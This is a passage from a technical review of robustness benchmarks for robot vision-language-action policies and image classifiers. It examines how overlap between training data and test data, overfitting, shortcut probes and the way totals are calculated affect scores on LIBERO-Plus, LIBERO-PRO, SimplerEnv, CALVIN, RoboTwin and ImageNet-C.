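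Qwen3OFT and OpenVLA-OFT_m were both trained without perturbed data, and their total scores are within a point of each other. But Qwen3OFT is 33 points better on starting poses, 10 points worse on cameras and 9 points worse on noise. The difference on starting poses is nearly as large as the 37 points that perturbation training added on cameras. So when a perturbation-trained policy beats a different zero-shot policy on one perturbation family, the training data is only one possible reason. Comparing versions of the same model trained with and without perturbed data is much safer.

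Even the totals aren't all calculated the same way. The totals that Shen and colleagues list for π0.5 and VLA-Adapter are plain averages of the seven family scores. With the benchmark's weights, they would be about 63.6% and 59.4%. LoopVLA's total is 65.8% in their table and 66.5% in their text, while the weighted family scores give 66.3%. Differences of a point or so between rows of a LIBERO-Plus table may therefore come only from how the totals were calculated.

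### What a zero-shot score of 80% would mean

If a policy trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations matched OpenVLA-OFT+'s score of 79.5%, this would show that perturbed training data is not necessary for such a score. It wouldn't show that OpenVLA-OFT+ had merely fitted the benchmark, since one policy could reach that score by generalizing and another by training on the perturbations. It also wouldn't show that the two were equally robust, since policies with equal total scores can score very differently on individual perturbation families.

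The zero-shot policy would probably still do better on an unlisted perturbation, because its total isn't inflated by training on the listed ones. How much better depends on its training before LIBERO. "Zero-shot" describes only the last stage of training, and many VLAs are first trained on large collections of robot recordings. These may include varied cameras, lights and backgrounds, so a policy may already have been trained on some of the benchmark's perturbation families in another form.

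Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, measured how much earlier training on robot data matters. StarVLA-α is Qwen3-VL with a simple action output, nearly the same design as Qwen3OFT, and its standard version has no robot-specific pretraining. They compared this version with copies that first trained on other robot data, including one that trained on 25,000 randomized demonstrations from the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. They kept the model, the fine-tuning on the target tasks and the other settings the same.

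| First trained on | RoboTwin, tidy scenes, % | RoboCasa-GR1, % |
|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment, real robots | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1, robots partly matching RoboTwin's | 63.6 | 35.4 |
| RoboTwin's randomized demonstrations | 79.7 | 33.3 |

The first column gives RoboTwin scores after fine-tuning on 50 tidy demonstrations per task, and the second gives RoboCasa-GR1 scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations for each of 24 tabletop tasks with a simulated humanoid. Pretraining on RoboTwin's randomized data raised the RoboTwin score by 29 points and lowered the RoboCasa-GR1 score by 20. The randomization probably didn't cause the drop, because pretraining on the other two collections also lowered the RoboCasa-GR1 score. All three collections used robots that differ from the humanoid. The advantage on RoboTwin shrank to less than a point (88.8%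 against 88.2%) once the final fine-tuning included 500 randomized demonstrations per task.

These results make it hard to predict which way pretraining biases a comparison on LIBERO-Plus. Broad robot data can help, hurt or make no difference, depending on how closely it matches the target. The underlying image-and-text model matters too. When Ye and colleagues trained one policy on several benchmarks together, it scored 59.8% on RoboTwin's randomized scenes when started from random weights and 87.8% when started from Qwen3-VL, which had not been trained on robot data.

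Batch size can matter as much. In the same multi-benchmark training, Ye and colleagues raised it from 64 to 512 while keeping the total amount of training the same. Success rose from 40.0% to 57.3% on RoboCasa-GR1 and from 81.3% to 88.7% on RoboTwin's randomized scenes. Fei and colleagues report conflicting batch sizes for OpenVLA-OFT+. This discrepancy could therefore affect comparisons with other policies, although the effect may be smaller on a single benchmark than in Ye and colleagues' mixture.

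### Which results say how the policy was trained

Papers differ in how clearly they state whether a policy trained on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. Shen and colleagues clearly describe their scores as zero-shot in their experimental settings, results caption and appendix. Their comparison is less helpful because it omits OpenVLA-OFT, whose zero-shot total of 69.6% is higher than that of Qwen3OFT, the strongest baseline they include. LoopVLA scores about three points below Qwen3OFT. They also describe LIBERO-Plus as introducing "unseen task compositions", although most of its instances are familiar tasks under changed conditions.

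*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ABot-M0, another VLA, on LIBERO-Plus using its LIBERO-trained weights without further training. It states that each instance gets one rollout, that the total is the average over all instances, and that each family's score uses that family's own number of instances. A reader could use these details to avoid the mismatch in Shen and colleagues' totals. The paper gives no overall ranking of the models it studied, partly because their test procedures differ.

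Libra-VLA reports scores for the same model before and after fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus training set. This is the most useful format so far because it removes most differences in architecture and pretraining from the comparison, although only a matched control could show that the perturbations caused the gain.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* notes in the caption of its first leaderboard that OpenVLA-OFT+ had additional training on LIBERO-Plus data. But the leaderboard lists it with the ordinary VLAs, not in the separate robustness-oriented group with RIPT-VLA and Anchor-Align. A reader who skips the caption would take OpenVLA-OFT+ for another general-purpose policy and miss that its mediocre score is evidence about perturbation training.

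The official LIBERO-Plus project page has the same weakness, which matters more there because the page presents the benchmark's own leaderboard as a rigorous way to track generalization. In describing the leaderboard, Fei and colleagues explain how they used four representative models to sort the instances into five difficulty levels, but they set no rule about training data. They compare the camera score of 92.8% with "the next best model" without mentioning that the other models had no perturbed training data. They also write that the training conditions "differ substantially from the evaluation scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with training camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the test. Without a rule about training data, a developer who submits a zero-shot policy would compete directly with policies trained on the benchmark's perturbation families, and would have a strong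 reason to train on them too.

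## Audits that change the test or the training data

SimplerEnv, a benchmark that recreates real robot setups in simulation, has no rule about training data either. Developers usually train policies for it on recordings of the real robot, and readers take a high score as a sign that a policy can bridge the gap between those recordings and the simulator. Jiang and colleagues checked whether a developer could get the same score by removing that gap. This was part of an audit of five benchmarks: LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0, the household benchmark RoboCasa, and CALVIN, in which a robot follows chains of instructions at a table. They looked for high scores that depend on where the training data came from, overfitting to a narrow or fixed test, shortcuts that let a policy score well without the skill, and reported gains that chance could explain.

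### Demonstrations recorded beside the test

SimplerEnv's test for the WidowX arm has four tasks, such as stacking one cube on another. Each task has 24 fixed starting layouts, so a full test is 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues used a script they wrote to record 120 successful demonstrations per task in the same simulator, five around each test layout. They moved the objects by only 2.5 millimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, with no earlier training on robot data.

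Together, the four small policies succeeded on 91 of 96 attempts (94.8%). The reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining on real and simulated robots, is 92 of 96 (95.8%). A somewhat larger model of the same design, trained on the usual real-robot recordings, scored 0.0%. The two small models also differ in other ways, such as whether one model handles all four tasks, but the source of the data is the obvious explanation for such a large gap.

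Jiang and colleagues don't claim that their policies are better than X-VLA. They adjusted the demonstration script until it produced a high-scoring policy, so 94.8% shows what is possible and is not an unbiased estimate. The published X-VLA score may also be too high. X-VLA had only four failures in total, so it must have stacked the cubes in at least 20 of 24 attempts (83%), but its success rate was only 59.7% when Jiang and colleagues reran that task under the standard time limit. They note that the reported scores for several policies were measured under longer limits.

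SimplerEnv's developers built it for policies trained on real recordings, and could reasonably call training in the simulator a misuse. But the leaderboard doesn't show which policies were trained in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training set or require each submission to report how close its training data are to the test.

This is a nearly pure case of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, since the intervention raised the score and did little else. Perturbation training on LIBERO-Plus is a milder case, because its training cameras were about nine centimetres from the test cameras, rather than 2.5 millimetres, and its data covered many kinds of change. The SimplerEnv result shows that a policy can score 95% after learning almost nothing beyond conditions close to the test, but it doesn't show that OpenVLA-OFT+ learned as little as these small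 policies did.

### Changing the test inside the training range

A policy that fails after a change to the test may have been tuned to the official test, or it may never have had training data for the new condition. Jiang and colleagues raise this problem with LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, whose changes mostly fall outside LIBERO's training data. They instead change the test only in ways that the training data already cover. If a policy trained with blocks all over the table does well at the official block positions and badly at other positions from the same range, missing data can't be the reason.

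CALVIN's most common protocol trains policies on three table scenes and tests them on a fourth. Each attempt is a chain of five instructions, and the score is the average number completed. Blocks start anywhere within a range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same places. Jiang and colleagues redrew the test's block positions from the training range and changed nothing else.

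| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, redrawn positions | Drop (95% interval) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 (0.89–1.16) | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 (0.62–0.87) | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 (0.37–0.62) | 21% |

X-VLA completed the whole chain in 70.9% of attempts at the official positions and 45.9% at the redrawn ones. Jiang and colleagues call this distribution overfitting, meaning a fit to the narrow range of conditions used in the test. They point out that later policies drop by more percentage points, which fits a field gradually adapting to its benchmark. But all three policies lost nearly the same share of their original scores, which one would also expect if the official positions were simply easier to reach than most others. CALVIN's developers could make this argument, and add that fixed positions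 keep scores from different laboratories comparable. Running a scripted expert on both sets of positions would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on SimplerEnv's stacking task after swapping the colours in the instruction, putting the cubes on support blocks, or randomizing the positions of the cubes and the arm. Six of the twelve drops are clearly larger than zero. The largest was X-VLA's fall from 59.7% to 31.3% when the cubes stood on supports. Jiang and colleagues suspect that policies assume every cube rests on the table, because the benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge. Their evidence that these changes fall within the training range is weaker than for CALVIN. For raised cubes, it is mainly a count of words such as "tower", which appears in 282 of 53,192 recordings.

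Jiang and colleagues found almost no sample overfitting, which is a fit to the particular cases in a test, here LIBERO's fixed starting states. They used the generator that produced the official starting states to draw new ones, then ran three policies for 10,000 rollouts each. Success changed by at most 0.62 points, and all three 95% intervals include zero.

This reassuring result is narrow because LIBERO's test conditions hardly differ from its training conditions. A policy that covers that small range perfectly will pass any test inside it, however badly it does elsewhere. Tests inside and outside the training range measure different things, and training on perturbations changes which tests fall inside it. For example, a camera moved by 30 degrees is outside the range OpenVLA-OFT_m trained on but inside the range OpenVLA-OFT+ trained on.

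Jiang and colleagues also ask whether reported gains could be due to chance. When two policies are tested on the same rollouts, the answer depends on how often their outcomes differ, which their average scores don't show. Suppose one scores 97.0% and the other 97.5% over 2,000 rollouts. If the better policy fails only where the other also fails, their outcomes differ on 10 rollouts and the gap is about three standard errors. If they never fail on the same rollout, their outcomes differ on 110 and the gap is about one standard error. Using only published averages, Jiang and colleagues could prove significance for just 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The 11.6-point recovery on LIBERO-Plus is far too large for this to matter, but it could matter for the gains of two or three points on lighting and backgrounds. Every policy faces the same 10,030 instances there,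 so publishing the outcome of each one would settle such cases.

### A high score without language

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a probe, a deliberately limited policy of about 90 million parameters. It joins a pretrained image encoder to a small network that outputs actions, with no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. On LIBERO, it receives a task number instead of the written instruction, which is possible because the instructions come from a fixed public list.

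| Benchmark | Probe | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, new scene (tasks out of 5) | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, tidy scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

The LIBERO scores come from the best of several checkpoints, chosen by their results on the test itself. The final checkpoints average 95.1% instead of 97.6%, which is still close to the leading VLAs. A policy that cannot read can therefore nearly match the best LIBERO scores, so a high score there is no evidence that a policy understands instructions. Jiang and colleagues add that a high-scoring policy may still understand them.

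LIBERO's creators built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, where telling the robot which task to perform is legitimate. The probe therefore counts against the later use of LIBERO as a measure of general skill. It also matches the finding of Fei and colleagues that many VLAs tend to ignore their instructions, since training does little to make a policy use its instructions if the scene already identifies the task.

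Nobody has run the probe on LIBERO-Plus with perturbed training data. If this small model without language input also recovered 10 points or more, that would suggest that the recovery needs little general ability. Rewording the instructions could not lower its score, because it never receives them.

### RoboTwin 2.0 under two sets of rules

The small probe's seemingly respectable 59.4% on randomized scenes came after training that included such scenes. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 50 tidy and 500 randomized demonstrations for each of the 50 tasks, following what they describe as the protocol of recent methods. In the original benchmark, *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained each policy on only 50 tidy demonstrations per task and tested it on both tidy and randomized scenes. The original benchmark therefore tests robustness to conditions missing from those demonstrations.

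| Training demonstrations per task | Policy | Tidy scenes, % | Randomized scenes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tidy | ACT | 29.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 tidy | π0 | 46.4 | 16.3 |
| 50 tidy | DP3, which uses 3D data | 55.2 | 5.0 |
| 50 tidy + 500 randomized | Probe | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 50 tidy + 500 randomized | X-VLA | 72.8 | 72.8 |

With the larger training set, the gap between tidy and randomized scenes disappears. Some of the improvement must come from using eleven times as many demonstrations and training one model on all tasks instead of one per task. Still, the probe scores 43 points more than π0 on randomized scenes despite having no robot pretraining. Two papers can thus report a "randomized" score on RoboTwin 2.0 when only one of the policies was trained on randomized conditions. Jiang and colleagues exempt RoboTwin 2.0 from their data-source test because its training data are close to the test,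 but that is true only under the newer protocol.

RoboTwin 2.0 provides a generator and over 100,000 demonstrations intended for training on randomized data. It also compares pretraining on randomized scenes with pretraining on tidy ones, a control that many later experiments lack. It pretrains the policies π0 and RDT on 9,600 simulated demonstrations from 32 tasks, using either tidy or randomized scenes. Each policy then learns further tasks from 50 tidy demonstrations per task and is tested in randomized scenes.

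After tidy pretraining, RDT scored 14.6% and π0 24.9%. After randomized pretraining, they scored 24.8% and 29.1%. Tolerance of these changes therefore carried over somewhat to tasks the policies had trained on only in tidy scenes. The evidence is uneven, because half of RDT's gain comes from one task, stacking bowls, and π0 got worse on two of the eight tasks in the results. The text mentions only five unseen tasks, so a few of the eight may have been part of the pretraining. The randomized pretraining included every kind of variation in the test, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to held-out families.

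### Memorized motions in LIBERO-PRO

*LIBERO-PRO* documents memorization, which the probe shows only to be possible. Besides swapping the salad dressing for soup, its developers moved the target object, removed it, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. In their published example, the arm followed nearly the same path every time and reached for an object that was no longer there.

They then tested three policies with 50 attempts per task. The *LIBERO PRO Webpage* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) lists results for each of the 40 tasks, and the averages are below.

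| Success rate, % | "OpenVLA" | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Objects look different | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Instruction reworded | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Different surroundings | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Objects start elsewhere | 0 | <1 | 21 |
| Different task in the same setting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The policy listed as OpenVLA is probably OpenVLA-OFT, since the original OpenVLA averages only 76.5% on LIBERO.

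The developers built the different task only from actions and objects that occur in the training data, so the policies had practised each part of it. The policies' almost complete failure suggests that the arm carried on with the old task. This would also explain the high scores on reworded instructions, because new wording can't confuse a policy that ignores the instruction.

The abstract's claim that performance collapses to 0.0% applies only to some of these changes. π0.5's 21% success rate came from very uneven results, with at least 88% success on seven tasks and none on 25. Either the moves were much milder in some tasks than in others, or the policy happened to have a usable motion for a few of the new positions.

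LIBERO's creators could repeat Jiang and colleagues' objection here. Because LIBERO's demonstrations barely vary the position of objects, failure at a new position may show only that the data were narrow. The experiments with a missing object and a nonsense instruction are better evidence of memorization, although *LIBERO-PRO* gives examples of these failures without counting how often they happen. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* provides some independent support for *LIBERO-PRO*. It reports that OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was at one of the two positions used in training, and in no more than half of those attempts.

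These results suggest that, among the changes in the table, new surroundings are the only one where adding visual variety to replayed motions could plausibly make a large difference. Rewording and new object appearances barely reduce these policies' performance, so there is little to recover. New positions and new tasks eliminate nearly all of it, but they require motions that a replay of the old demonstrations doesn't contain.

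### LIBERO-X and the reused trajectories

Wang and colleagues built LIBERO-X to avoid the narrow set of motions that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO inherit from LIBERO. They had people steer the simulated arm with a virtual-reality headset and recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has about six tasks, so a policy can't infer the task from the scene alone.

The test has five levels, and each adds a new change to the earlier ones:

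1. small shifts in object positions
2. larger shifts
3. rearranged scenes, for instance with the target and a distractor swapped
4. new colours, textures and sizes, along with unfamiliar objects
5. reworded instructions

Five VLAs fine-tuned on the new demonstrations averaged 39.4% on the first level and 8.2% on the last. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus's training data, a rare test of a perturbation-trained policy on another group's benchmark.

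| Success rate, % | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Plus data | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-X data | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| π0.5, trained on LIBERO-X data | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of motions, not the amount of data, drives robust generalization, since OpenVLA-OFT scored lower when trained on LIBERO-Plus, which has about eight times as many trajectories as LIBERO-X. The comparison can't fully support that conclusion, because the test scenes are modified versions of LIBERO-X's own training scenes, and the first level closely resembles the training data. The version trained on LIBERO-X had therefore practised in the scenes the test was built from, while the version trained on LIBERO-Plus faced new scenes and new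 tasks. By the reasoning that Jiang and colleagues apply to SimplerEnv, the 28-point gap could come largely from how close the training data were to the test. LIBERO-X also stops an attempt after 1.1 times the average human time, which could penalize a policy that learned its pace from other demonstrations.

The experiment lacks a control, an OpenVLA-OFT trained only on ordinary LIBERO data. If the control also scored about 1%, the result would show that LIBERO's tasks prepare a policy poorly for LIBERO-X, with or without perturbations. A score of 5% or 10% would mean that the perturbed data had made the policy worse. The control could not score much below 1%, so the experiment could detect at most a very small benefit from perturbation training.

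Fei and colleagues could answer that they replayed motions to make a policy tolerate visual changes in tasks it already knows, and never claimed that it would learn new ones. Wang and colleagues also have a fair defence. When a benchmark supplies varied training data for its own scenes, researchers can attribute a failure to the policy more confidently than if the policy had never had suitable data. Even π0.5 solved only two thirds of the easiest level.

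None of these three audits trains a policy on one perturbation family and tests it on another. Jiang and colleagues never fine-tune on a single kind of change, and *LIBERO-PRO* tests released policies without further training. LIBERO-X comes closest, because LIBERO-Plus's training data contain no moved target objects and LIBERO-X's first two levels consist almost entirely of them. But those levels also introduce new scenes and tasks, so a policy that had learned to tolerate shifted objects in LIBERO's kitchens could still have scored close to zero.

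## Evidence from image classification on unseen corruptions

Image classification researchers ran into the same problem several years before roboticists did. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a robustness test for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. A network's score is its average error, scaled so that hard corruptions like fog don't count for more than mild ones.

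Hendrycks and Dietterich expected that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. They told researchers not to train on those corruptions, since doing so would lead people to overestimate a network's robustness. They allowed training on other distortions and asked anyone who did train on the test corruptions to say so clearly. For tuning, they supplied four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens, and altered colour saturation. Fei and colleagues did nearly the opposite with LIBERO-Plus, providing a training set made from the same perturbation families as the test.

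### Noise training that failed, and noise training that worked

Some of the evidence behind that warning comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday categories such as dog and chair. Each network was trained on one kind of distortion, at the same strengths as in the test, and beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close to the chance level of 6% on uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

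Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. These networks did well on the eight distortions they were trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%, so training on the other distortions brought roughly a tenth of the gain from training on the noise itself.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions absent from their training. However, those networks had trained for twice as long, and a network that trained longer on uniform noise alone also improved. The researchers concluded that the extra training may explain most of the improvement.

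Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from plain Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, added noise to half the images in each batch, and tuned the noise strength σ (for pixel values from 0 to 1). The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, with the three noise corruptions separated from the other twelve.

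| Accuracy, % | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 27 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's own strengths | 65 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 | 58 | 47.1 | 49.4 |

The two noise-trained networks have almost the same total, but the one trained at the test's own strengths is better on noise and worse on everything else. They are a real but milder example of the hypothetical policies A and B. If noise counts as the trained family, the transfer ratio is about 0.08 for the network trained at the test's strengths and 0.15 for the other. The best σ was larger than that of any Gaussian noise in the test, where the maximum is 0.38.

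A ratio of 0.15 is low, but a gain of 4.8 points across twelve corruptions is still useful. Accuracy rose by 11 points on frosted-glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression, stayed the same on brightness and contrast, and fell by 2 on fog. The corruptions with the largest gains destroy fine detail, as noise does, so the network probably learned to rely less on it. Rusak and colleagues chose σ using results on ImageNet-C itself, so these figures are slightly inflated.

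Rusak and colleagues suggest that they saw a fair amount of transfer, and Geirhos and colleagues saw none, because of severity. Geirhos and colleagues used salt-and-pepper noise that replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and they added uniform noise to grey images with the contrast cut to 30%. A network may need a special solution for images that degraded, which would have little use elsewhere. The starting point matters too, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained with noise from scratch. Nobody varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. But transfer between similar noises is clearly possible. The network trained only on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 went from 24% to 57% on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise.

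Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. Rusak and colleagues tested a larger network that other researchers had trained against adversarial perturbations, tiny changes computed to fool a network. Its accuracy on fog was 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same size. On low or high contrast, its accuracy was 9.3%, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary network.

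Rusak and colleagues put a network's overall score in brackets if its training data included a corruption from the test. The LIBERO-Plus leaderboard does not mark this kind of overlap between training and test data.

### Measuring the distance between training and test

Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough to keep the training and test images distinct. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on augmentations (altered copies) of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Augmentations that shifted or rotated the picture helped a great deal, while colour changes didn't help at all. Their augmentation method overlays several altered copies of each picture, and a few shifted copies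 overlaid this way look like blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and compared its last hidden layer before and after a transformation t, averaged over a sample of images x:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are close if they shift the network's internal representation in a similar way. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest augmentation a in a large sample A:

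$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They use the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few relevant examples are enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

They then built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic image edits, trained a network with each, and checked whether distance predicted error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions (1 would mean that the schemes have the same order by distance and by error), but it was weak for JPEG compression, pixelation and brightness. The weak result for brightness matters for robots because lighting is one of the perturbation families in LIBERO-Plus.

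If closeness explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, gains should shrink on corruptions that are far from it. Mintun and colleagues tested this with a new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They sampled 100,000 sets of ten and kept only those on which an ordinary network's error rate was within one percentage point of its rate on ImageNet-C. From these sets, they picked the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. Without the limit on error rate, the search would mostly have picked the harshest corruptions. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation scheme performed.

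The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 with different augmentation schemes. The last column is the improvement over the baseline on the new set divided by the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Scheme | What it does to training images | Error on ImageNet-C, % | Error on ImageNet-C-bar, % | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard cropping and mirroring | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | Applies edits found by automated search | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.65 |
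| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints them in the style of artworks | 52.4 | 55.8 | 0.33 |
| AugMix | Blends chains of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | 0.60 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial noise training | Adds noise learned to fool the network | 48.8 | 53.9 | 0.41 |
| DeepAugment | Passes them through a damaged image-processing network | 46.6 | 51.0 | 0.58 |
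| DeepAugment + AugMix | Both of the above | 41.0 | 48.3 | 0.55 |

Every scheme has a higher error on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. This difference is several times larger than the variation between the five training runs behind each figure. The last three rows are less certain because Mintun and colleagues used single networks released by other groups. The ranking was similar on CIFAR-10, where Patch Gaussian again kept the smallest share of its gain.

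Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new corruptions are harder for good networks in general, using five strong networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. These networks did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions. One of them, trained first on a very large set of hashtagged Instagram photographs, had 38.1% error on the old set and 39.2% on the new one. It improved on the baseline by about as much on the new corruptions as on the old, and no augmentation scheme in the table did the same.

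The remaining gain also depends on which held-out corruptions the test includes. All schemes helped on "blue noise sample", which Mintun and colleagues acknowledge resembles impulse noise despite its large measured distance. Without this corruption and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline, while AugMix would still be three percentage points better than the baseline.

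Mintun and colleagues conclude that broad schemes keep more of their gain because they are more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. Breadth also does little harm. On CIFAR-10, training only on the AugMix edits closest to the test corruptions lowered error by only about a point compared with the full mixture, while training only on the most distant edits raised it by about five points. They recommend splitting corruption types into training, validation and test sets, as one does with images, and note that Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions are too similar to ImageNet-C for this purpose. A robot benchmark could use the same measure of distance to choose its held-out families.

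### Corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover

A feature-space distance predicts transfer without measuring it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured transfer directly between pairs of corruptions. For corruptions c₁ and c₂, they train one network on images with c₁, an identical one on images with c₂ and a third on ordinary images. Each network's robustness R to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

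$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two corruption-trained networks and "std" is the ordinary one. The first fraction is the gain on c₂ from training on c₁, divided by the gain on c₂ from training on c₂ itself. It works like a transfer ratio, with the advantage that both gains are on the same corruption, so a high starting score limits both. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means no transfer on balance.

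Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for all pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. This took thirty networks and two weeks on one GPU. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped heavily, so ImageNet-C measures similar skills several times. They also looked for corruptions that overlap with none of the 15 and found two. "Border" covers the edge of the picture with a uniform frame, and "obstruction" replaces a square patch, between about 5% and 29% of the image, with one flat value.

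They then tested released networks that other researchers had made robust to ImageNet-C. The table gives errors as a percentage of the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better.

| Network | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
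| Adversarial noise training | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved most on the overlapping group. Three did worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions, and DeepAugment, which gained the most on the overlapping group, lost the most. The overlapping score would not reflect these losses because it sets negative values to zero. Obstruction resembles a partly covered lens, which no family in LIBERO-Plus represents. The released networks had different training recipes, so augmentation may not be the only cause, but the results show that a large recovery on listed corruptions can accompany a loss on others.

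### Gains that reached real photographs

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results. It introduces DeepAugment and tests it, along with other methods, on several new sets of real images. Neither DeepAugment nor AugMix uses any of ImageNet-C's corruptions, but combining them sharply reduced the error on ImageNet-C. It also helped on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. On 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the combination reduced the error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while training with speckle noise alone reduced it by less than two points. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as evidence against an earlier claim that gains on synthetic corruptions don't carry over to natural changes.

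"Disjoint" here means that no edit has the same name as a test corruption, but Mintun and colleagues had shown that such edits can still closely resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues had noticed that one AugMix edit, which reduces the number of colours, resembles JPEG compression. Such similarities may explain part of the gain on ImageNet-C, but a distorted photograph has much less in common with a picture of an embroidered lighthouse. Mintun and colleagues suggest that synthetic gains reach real images when the two are perceptually similar, though they didn't test this.

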